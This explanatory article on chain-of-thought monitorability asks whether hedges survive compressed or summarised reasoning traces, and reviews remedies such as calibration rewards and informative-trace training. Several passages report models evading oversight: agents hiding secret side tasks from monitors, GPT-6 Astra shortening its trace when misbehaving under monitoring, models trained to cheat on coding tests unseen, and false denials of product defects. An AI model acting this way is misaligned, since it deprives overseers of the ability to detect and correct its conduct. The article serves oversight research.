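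Rebuilding the dictionary for the terser model might not help either. A phrase must appear in at least nine calibration traces to enter the dictionary, and a model that expresses doubt rarely and in varied wording may have no phrase that appears that often. The list of hedges would then be empty, and every trace would count as unhedged. An attempt to build the dictionaries for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from only 15 traces similarly produced no usable phrases. The method also has no upper limit that would switch off its first stage when suspiciously many traces are unhedged.

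### What happened with thought summaries

The *SELFDOUBT* experiment did include some compressed text, because three of its seven models supplied thought summaries.

| Model | Text supplied | Traces without hedges | Right answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Full trace | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | Full trace | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Full trace | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Full trace | 25.7% | 96.6% |
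| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 0.9% | 57.1% |

35.4 per cent of summaries contained no hedges, compared with 17.7 per cent of full traces. But unhedged summaries were just as reliable as unhedged full traces, with pooled accuracies of 96.2 and 96.0 per cent.

Gemini's low score of 57.1 per cent is very uncertain because it comes from only seven answers, four of which were marked right. The plausible range is 25 to 84 per cent. The annotator who reviewed the errors also attributed all three of Gemini's to grading or the answer key, which would mean that all seven answers were right.

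Only seven of Gemini's 775 summaries were counted as unhedged, which may be because the cutoff for counting a phrase as a hedge was too low. It was 0.05 for Gemini, the lowest of the seven models, compared with 0.08 for Claude and up to 0.20 for the others. A low cutoff lets in phrases that are only slightly closer to hedging than to checking, and some of these may have been ordinary wording that appears in nearly every summary. The researchers instead point out that Gemini's compressed summaries supplied very few phrases for the dictionaries, but a shortage of hedging phrases should produce more unhedged summaries. Gemini was also the most affected when the researchers rebuilt all the dictionaries from a different set of questions. The average AUROC of its combined score fell by 4.0 points, compared with less than 1 point for every other model.

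Hedges remained informative in summaries from the two models other than Gemini. The hedge-to-verify ratio had an average AUROC of 0.77 on full traces and 0.73 on summaries, but without Gemini the summary average was 0.76.

| Method | AUROC on full traces | AUROC on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| *SELFDOUBT* | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trace length plus stated confidence | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 0.77 | 0.73 |
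| Trace length alone | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The case for counting hedges in summaries is still weak, because a simpler method did as well. *SELFDOUBT* beat trace length plus stated confidence in 9 of 12 comparisons on full traces, a statistically significant result, but in only 3 of 9 on summaries. Someone who has only a summary can therefore use its length and the model's stated confidence, and probably lose nothing by ignoring the hedges.

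Summaries may hide more when the task is to detect misconduct. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which an agent tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Access to GPT-5's full traces raised the monitors' detection rate by more than 50 percentage points, while access to Claude Sonnet 4.5's summarised traces had a much smaller effect. METR suggests that the summaries may be partly responsible, but also notes that monitors caught Claude very often without its reasoning, which left little room for improvement.

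### Why summaries can't settle the question about training

We can't infer the effects of length training from summaries, although both produce shorter text with fewer hedges. The 98.1 per cent for Claude is therefore not grounds for reassurance about length training, nor is the 57.1 per cent for Gemini grounds for concern.

A summariser works from a finished trace, so it can leave out a doubt that the model later resolved, along with the resolution, and keep a doubt that the model never resolved. This would make the remaining hedges more informative. A length reward changes the trace itself, so an unresolved doubt may never appear in it. The reward also does nothing to favour the hedges a reader would find useful.

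No model in the experiment supplied both a full trace and a summary of it, so comparing full traces with summaries also meant comparing different models. GPT-OSS 20B left out hedges three times as often as Qwen3 14B and seven times as often as Qwen3 4B, although all three supplied full traces. Differences between models are therefore large enough to explain the gap between full traces and summaries. Claude's unhedged answers might be so accurate mainly because Claude gets most of these questions right.

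Researchers could test this fairly on open models today by keeping the model and the questions the same. To test summaries, they could have a second model summarise Qwen3's full traces and count the hedges in both versions. To test length training, they could compare Qwen3's traces before and after the training. If the share of unhedged traces rose from 10 to 40 per cent and those traces stayed 96 per cent accurate, the model would have dropped hedges mainly where it was right. If their accuracy instead fell to 85 per cent while overall accuracy stayed the same, the result would match the random case above.

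### How do current traces read?

Hedges can also become harder to count in traces that still contain just as much doubt. The best-known examples come from OpenAI. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) summarises a podcast interview with Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that works with OpenAI. Schoen's job includes reading the raw traces of OpenAI's models, which few outsiders can do.

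As training went on, some words became far more common in these traces than in normal English, including "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade". Schoen estimates that these words have roughly their English meaning about a third of the time and are unclear the rest of the time. In one case, "disclaimer illusions" appeared in the middle of a mathematics problem, and the model then carried on with the calculation. The estimate is one expert's and covers only a handful of words, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of a typical trace is unreadable.

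The grammar is often clipped too. One recurring phrase, "let's craft message to final", leaves out the articles and seems to mean that the model should now write its answer for the user. Schoen compares this style to hasty notes on a phone and attributes it to the lack of any pressure on the model to write standard English in its trace.

Clipped grammar alone is not much of a problem for oversight. In the jacket problem, a model could write:

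> Or 25% of old price → 80? Unlikely, discount usually off current. 75.

This has almost no function words, but it still includes the alternative, the doubt about it and the reason for rejecting it. A reader loses very little compared with the full sentences in the first section. A word list might miss more, because it would have to include "unlikely" and count the question mark as a sign of doubt. If the model wrote "prob 75", a list containing only "probably" would miss it.

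Words with new meanings are a harder problem. The embedding model behind the *SELFDOUBT* dictionaries relies on what words mean in ordinary text. It might place "illusions" near "seemingly", one of the hedging seeds, even if the reasoning model uses "illusions" to mean something else. The error would affect every trace that contains the word.

Models can also switch languages while reasoning. Apollo reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, wrote 0.55 per cent of its reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English, but an English word list would miss any hedges among them.

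### Unintelligible or only unfamiliar?

Researchers disagree about how worrying this style is. Some expect it to emerge by default, because rewarding right answers doesn't keep a word's meaning fixed. Others point out that traces from Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen models look much more like ordinary English, even though several of these models are more capable than o3, the OpenAI model with the most notorious examples. They think the strange wording is an accident of how OpenAI trained particular models, and that later models may have picked it up from their predecessors' traces.

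Developers may have trained traces to be readable, so readable traces don't settle the argument. DeepSeek did this openly with DeepSeek-R1. For most commercial models, outsiders don't know how much the developer shaped the traces through training.

A monitor can learn to read odd words if their meaning is stable, but not if it changes from one sentence to the next. "Craft" seems to have a stable meaning, since Schoen worked out its usual role from many examples. "Myself" is another example. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other, a model used the capitalised word for the copy of the model running at that moment, and reasoned that it could betray the other player because the copies disappear once they have their reward. A monitor could still recognise this plan despite the strange wording.

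To find out, a developer could have a second model translate the odd passages into plain English and let the original model continue from the translation. If it still reached the right answer just as often, the translation must have kept the information needed to reach it. The developer could then count hedges in the translation, though the translator might have added or removed some. The test would be better at checking whether calculations survived translation than whether expressions of doubt did, because a translation could lose every hedge without affecting the answer.

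Outsiders can't resolve much of this themselves. In December 2025, OpenAI compared the monitorability of its own models with that of models from other developers. The outside models with full traces were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* argues that developers should give third parties access to traces and publish four indicators, including how natural the traces are. It audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none disclosed all four. Most of the evidence on hedges therefore comes from open models and older commercial ones, and may not apply to the most capable systems.

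### Reasoning that never reaches the trace

All these methods work only if a model writes something down, and models can increasingly solve fairly hard problems without doing so. Guan and colleagues gave this as one reason to expect monitorability to decline, since larger models may rely less on their traces and new architectures may not need them.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models with lower perplexity reason better without a written trace, and so do models with certain changes to their architecture. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It equals 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. A model with an average surprisal of two bits therefore has a perplexity of 4, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.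 *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also reports a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to reason without a written trace.

According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. The institute's own paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

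An empty trace contains no hedges, so the first stage of *SELFDOUBT* would accept every answer with an empty trace. This would do little harm on easy questions. But if a model attempts hard problems without writing any reasoning, and gets half of them wrong, the rule would accept those wrong answers too.

If a trace expresses no doubt, the model may have found the answer obvious, or it may have weighed several answers internally and written only its choice. A reader can't tell which happened. Podolak and Verma's experiment suggests that the second can happen, since their model's repeated short answers revealed uncertainty that its stated confidence did not. Their model was much weaker than Astra, which might be better at reporting its confidence without writing out its reasoning first.

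### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses *recurrent depth*. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, sends information through some of its layers again before writing each token, so it can do more steps in a row without using its trace as working memory. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development" for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Critics fear the design is a step towards *neuralese*, or reasoning in internal states that people can't read.

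Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence, and reads the reply as an argument that OpenAI has used it cautiously. A limit like this preserves some of the trace, because the model still has to write a good deal on long problems. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, each depending on the one before. A model that can do five steps per token needs about 20 tokens to carry the intermediate results forward, and a model with twice the depth needs about 10.

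Like the necessity argument in the first section, this reassurance applies much less to doubt than to intermediate results. If a model can weigh the second reading of the jacket discount between one token and the next, that reading may not appear in the trace either. The depth figure doesn't measure how often this happens. Researchers could look for it by asking Astra the same ambiguous questions repeatedly and comparing how often its answers vary to how often its traces mention the ambiguity.

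Doubts about whether to act could disappear in the same way. In OpenAI's tests, Astra sometimes shortened its trace disproportionately when it knew that a monitor was present and it was doing something wrong. A short trace without "am I allowed to do this?" could be a warning sign, but its low hedge count would look reassuring.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the institute's tests, newer models were better than older ones at leaving out content when explicitly told to, but they still had trouble doing so consistently over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. A request for brief, confident reasoning could count as an instruction to leave out doubts, and a short trace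 would give the model fewer chances to reveal one by mistake.

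## Can expressed uncertainty be preserved or replaced?

A developer who shortens a model's reasoning traces can try to keep the hedges in them or measure the model's uncertainty in some other way. Rewarding hedges, the most obvious way to restore them, would probably make them useless as evidence of uncertainty.

### Why not reward hedges?

In the second section's example, a writer is doubtful about 30 claims in every 100, and hedges 60 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. A hedged claim therefore has a 56 per cent chance of being doubtful, compared with 30 per cent for all claims. Suppose a model starts with the same habits, and training adds a small bonus for every hedge. The model can also earn the bonus by hedging claims it is sure of. If it hedges half of those, the chance that a hedged claim is doubtful falls to 34 per cent (18 in 53). If it hedges everything, the chance is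 30 per cent, the same as for all claims. A grader that prefers confident reasoning would do similar damage by removing hedges whether or not the model is sure.

The simplest way to preserve expressed uncertainty is to leave the reasoning trace out of the reward. OpenAI argues that this teaches a model that it won't be punished for what it writes there. The method requires the developer to control what graders see and a monitor to have access to the full trace. It also rules out length penalties, because they make the reward depend on the trace, so the developer has to pay for long reasoning.

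Training can change a model's reasoning trace even when only the output is rewarded. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. Training a model to produce safe-looking outputs may also lead it to produce safe-looking traces, as Korbak and colleagues warned. And because each token depends on the earlier ones, a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. If graders preferred confident answers, hedges might disappear from traces in the same way, though the paper is about safety rather than confidence. The paper's two countermeasures improved monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

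### When OpenAI graded traces by accident

Direct pressure on traces doesn't always damage them. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that models learned to hide their reasoning in some experiments, while in others the traces stayed readable. OpenAI has since added evidence from its own products, after discovering that some automated graders had been given the traces of models in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts used in training.

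OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Seeing the traces had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability, but didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and estimates that the evidence removes about 80 per cent of the concern the incident would otherwise cause. The remaining concern is about rare content. Suppose one in 1,000 of the affected traces mentioned a dangerous goal, and the grader marked down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in its monitorability score. This would involve only 15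 per million training attempts (the review says 150, apparently because of an arithmetic error), but companies now do so much reinforcement learning that even a tiny share might matter. The reviewer roughly estimates a 3 per cent chance that the grading suppressed such mentions.

The result is more reassuring about hedges. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces, including pressure to sound more confident. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident did in any released model. Redwood Research finds this compelling evidence that the accident was too small to change such properties substantially. But a length penalty normally applies to far more than 1.5 per cent of attempts, so the result doesn't show that hedges would survive one.

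### Training for informative traces

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose an extra training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the output. This stage maximises the mutual information between the trace and the output, given the question.

In practice, the model writes several traces and outputs for each question. The researchers then calculate how probable each output is after its own trace, and how probable it is on average across all the traces:

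reward = log (probability after its own trace / average probability across all traces)

The reward is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability after its own trace and its average probability across all the traces, divided by the length of the output. Suppose the model attempts the jacket problem four times, and one attempt ends in 75 euros. The answer "75" has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three, so the average is 0.3. If the answer is a single token, the reward is log₂(0.9/0.3), or 1.58 bits. If all four traces made "75" equally probable, the reward would be zero, because the choice of trace would provide no information about the answer.

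The method caps the highest rewards within each group, so that training concentrates on the less informative traces. It also limits how far the model can change the outputs it produces from a given trace. Otherwise, the model could raise its reward by inventing a private code in which, for example, "marinade" stood for 75. The training uses no labels for good or bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular monitor.

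The researchers tested the method on three models whose traces had become less informative for different reasons.

| What degraded the traces | Measure | Before recovery | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A length penalty | Judge's monitorability score, from 0 to 4 | 3.48 | About 3.66 |
| Training to cheat on coding tests without alerting a monitor | Cheating that a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
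| Training on documents about monitoring and the threat of shutdown | False denials of product defects that a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The most impressive result is in coding, where the monitor's g-mean² rose from 0.01 to 0.36 while its false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. The model also cheated in 27 per cent of attempts instead of 86 per cent. Its traces became more than four times as long, but that doesn't explain the monitor's improvement, because the monitor caught only 3.9 per cent of the cheating by a model that was simply rewarded for writing traces of about the same length. The traces of the customer-support model that denied defects stayed the same length.

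The compression result matters most here, but it is weaker. A length penalty had cut GPT-OSS-120B's typical trace on difficult science questions from 681 to 230 tokens and lowered its monitorability score from 3.79 to 3.48. The extra training recovered 56 per cent of that loss while keeping 80 per cent of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered only 24 per cent of the monitorability loss and kept 73 per cent of the savings. The length penalty had also lowered AIME accuracy from 78 to 59 per cent, and the extra training raised it to 64 per cent.

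Unlike in the coding test, rewarding longer traces was competitive with the new method here, so some of what compression removed may come back whenever the model has more room to write. The exact scores are also uncertain, since another part of the paper reports 3.47 for the recovered model and 3.48 for the compressed model. But when three judges scored the same traces from both models, they all gave the recovered model a lead of 0.18 or 0.19 points.

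### Did the hedges come back?

None of these measures counts hedges. In the compression test, a judge scored each trace separately on how easy it was to follow and whether it contained the reasoning behind the output, so a trace with no hedges could score well on both.

The reward may even slightly discourage unresolved doubt. If a trace ends with "so it's definitely 75", the answer "75" might have a probability of 0.95. If it ends with "probably 75, though it could be 80", the probability might be 0.70. If the answer has a probability of 0.1 under each of the other three traces, the confident trace gets a reward of 1.60 bits and the hedged one gets 1.49. The cap on high rewards could remove this difference. A hedge would be rewarded if the output repeated it, since the trace would then help predict an output containing "probably". But the objective gives the model no reason to record a doubt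 that doesn't affect the output.

Recovery can still bring back alternatives that the model considered and rejected. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which the compressed and recovered models both correctly chose H on a multiple-choice question about neural networks. The compressed model wrote that many of the statements were false and that H was true. The recovered model went through all ten options, gave reasons for several of them, and wrote "maybe" about "None of the above". A reader who favoured another option could learn more from the recovered model's trace.

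In another example, both traces expressed doubt, but only one resolved it properly. The task was to count the solutions of an equation between 0 and 2π, excluding the endpoints. The compressed trace raised the possibility of solutions on the boundaries, but it checked only two of the 15 cases, missed the one that mattered and concluded "So fine". The recovered trace went through the cases one at a time, raised the doubt "endpoints maybe excluded?" at the first, and corrected the final answer from 150 to 149. Counting hedges would have been a poor way to tell these traces apart. The examples were chosen by the researchers, so they can't show how often the training has this effect.

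There is better evidence that the training makes traces more consistent with outputs. Before this training, the coding model often described a general solution in its trace and then wrote a program that hard-coded the expected test results. Afterwards, the trace more often described what the program did. This would help a monitor looking for cheating, even if the trace never indicates how sure the model is.

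*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that monitoring requires some mutual information between trace and output, but that this is not enough, because the monitor may fail to extract it. It is also unknown whether the gains would survive further training or a model actively trying to evade monitoring.

### A reward for honest confidence

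A developer can also let hedges go and train the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. Such training does reward an expression of uncertainty, but the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so the model can't earn it by always sounding unsure. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use this reward, where p is the confidence the model states:

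- right answer: 2p − p²
- wrong answer: −p²

Suppose the model's answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | **0.49** |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The honest figure earns the most. If q is the true chance of being right, the average reward is

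q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = q² − (p − q)²

The last term is zero when p equals q and lowers the reward otherwise. The q² term also rewards accuracy. Without this incentive, a model could get a perfect calibration score by giving wrong answers and stating zero confidence in them.

On factual questions, this training reduced calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and left accuracy almost unchanged at about 35 per cent. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70 per cent confidence fell from 88.6 to 3.9 per cent.

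*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. The confidence stated before reasoning should match the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and the confidence stated afterwards should match whether this particular attempt is right. If three of four attempts succeed, the target before reasoning is 75 per cent for all four, while the target after reasoning is 100 per cent for the three right attempts and zero for the wrong one. The first figure therefore measures how difficult the question is for the model, and only the second can separate right and wrong attempts at the same question.

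In *CALIBER*, calibration training reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error on mathematics problems from 0.208 to 0.028 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.81. Accuracy was 78.0 per cent, about one point below that of a model trained only to answer correctly.

The results were worse on unfamiliar material. On graduate-level science questions, the AUROC was only 0.59. On SimpleQA, where the model got 5 per cent of the answers right, calibration error was still 0.30. The model's confidence also changed very little during reasoning. On questions outside its training area, it rose by an average of 5 percentage points when the answer was right and fell by less than 4 when the answer was wrong.

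Reinforcement learning has trouble teaching a model to state low confidence if the model almost never does so before training. The model learns only from the confidence values it tries, and Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each value weakens proportionally as the model states it less often. After they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward equivalent to the one above, its accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

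The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each attempt is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's own result (100 per cent if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80 per cent and the wrong ones 30 per cent. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target, but learns to imitate reasoning only from correct attempts. Across 16 sets of questions and five reinforcement-learning methods, starting with CalibSFT improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers, while accuracy stayed similar.

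All three methods need training questions with answers that a program or judge can check. They can't easily teach a model to express doubt about whether it should delete a user's files, because that question often has no agreed answer.

### Can a model mark the doubtful step?

A final confidence figure doesn't show where in the reasoning the doubt arose. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a second model to write a special "uncertain" marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable, using a reward that depends on both the marker and the answer.

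| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0.0 |

If a model has a chance q of being right, its average reward is 7q − 2 without a marker and 3.5q with one, so writing the marker gives a higher average reward when q is below 57 per cent. A model that had learned this reward perfectly would use the marker as a yes-or-no signal of whether q is below that threshold.

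Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38 to 59 per cent. Accuracy also rose, from 18 to 29 per cent, but better formatting may explain part of that gain, because the share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 59 to nearly 100 per cent.

The marker can appear before the model settles on an answer, so the model can look something up first. In a test with 2,500 questions, the untrained model's answers exactly matched the reference 25.9 per cent of the time when it could not search for documents and 28.4 per cent when it always did. The model with the marker searched on 61 per cent of questions and reached 40.9 per cent. The model trained to state its confidence reached 41.6 per cent and searched less often. Both signals take only a few tokens, but each search requires the model to write a second answer.

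The reward is the same wherever the model puts the marker, so the marker's position is limited evidence of where the reasoning went wrong. A model that marked its first sentence on every hard question would get the same reward as one that marked the faulty step. Markers appeared throughout the responses instead of bunching at the end, but that doesn't show that they follow errors. To test this, researchers could insert an error at a known point and check whether the marker comes after it, as Kou and colleagues did with "wait".

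### Uncertainty from token probabilities

The remaining replacement doesn't depend on the model expressing anything. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, measured uncertainty at every token of a trace and summarised how it changed. They used three measures:

- the entropy of the next-token distribution
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token, which is highest when p is one half
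- how much small changes to the model's parameters would change that probability.

Applying each measure to both the next token and the model's eventual answer gave six curves per trace. Five numbers described each curve: its average near the beginning, middle and end, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier then used the resulting 30 numbers, the *uncertainty profile*, to predict whether the answer was right.

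The best AUROC was 0.807, for a small Qwen model on school mathematics. The AUROC still reached 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens, so the method could stop some bad attempts early. On logic puzzles, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 for one Llama model to 0.52, close to guessing, for the Qwen model. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and each model and set of questions had its own trained classifier, so a profile that works in one setting may fail in another.

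Each model also answered each question only once, so the profiles may partly measure difficulty. *REWIND* (2026) compares repeated answers to the same mathematics questions. Wrong answers had higher average token entropy than right ones on 88 per cent of the questions where both occurred, which difficulty can't explain. Across all the answers, average entropy had an AUROC of 0.746, without a classifier or 30 features.

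Token entropy doesn't lengthen a trace, and *ERR+* (2026) points out that it comes from scores the model computes anyway, although many commercial providers don't release them. Grünefeld and colleagues' third measure also requires the model's parameters, and the three curves about the eventual answer require extra computation at every step. These additions may not be worthwhile, since classifiers using a single curve reached up to 0.78.

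Entropy could also stop being a useful signal if developers trained on it. *ERR+* found that entropy falls more sharply in correct traces and then used such drops as a training reward. A model might learn to produce these drops in traces with wrong answers too, just as it might learn to produce hedges.

Even a good profile can't be interpreted without the text. In one example from Grünefeld and colleagues, Qwen3 had to work out "how much more likely" one dice event was than another. It considered both the difference and the ratio, chose the ratio, and answered 200 per cent instead of 25. Where it committed to the ratio, one of the uncertainty measures rose to about 2.4 times its average over the surrounding text. The measure also peaked elsewhere, including at some section headings, and a reader could tell what this peak was about only because the trace contained both interpretations.

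### What would a terse trace still leave out?

The approaches differ in who can use them and in how much of the saving from shorter reasoning they give up.

| Approach | Access needed | Cost in tokens | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the trace unrewarded | Control of training; the full trace | Full-length reasoning | Whether a hedge matches the model's confidence |
| Train for informative traces | The model's parameters; the full trace | About 18–28% of the tokens that compression saved | Doubts that don't affect the output |
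| Train for stated confidence | The model's parameters for training; only the output afterwards | A few tokens | Which alternatives the model considered, or where doubt arose |
| Train for a marker | The model's parameters for training; the trace afterwards | A few tokens, plus any searches | What the doubt is about |
| Token-level profile | Token probabilities, and parameters for some measures | None | Which alternatives the model considered |

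Forcing the model to answer partway through its reasoning, as Lorup did, can reveal some alternative answers, but only those that are its leading answer at one of the points where it is made to answer.

In the jacket problem, a terse model might answer "75 euros, 80 per cent confident". That figure could be calibrated and still not show that the other 20 per cent came from a different reading of the discount. Someone checking the answer would know it might be wrong, but not that they should ask the shop which price the discount applies to.

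The model could add "or 80 euros if the discount is on the old price", using about a dozen more tokens. None of the rewards for stated confidence would depend on whether this alternative was what made the model uncertain, so it could learn to add any plausible one. A developer could check by asking the model the same question many times. If about one answer in five is 80 euros, the stated alternative probably reflects real uncertainty.
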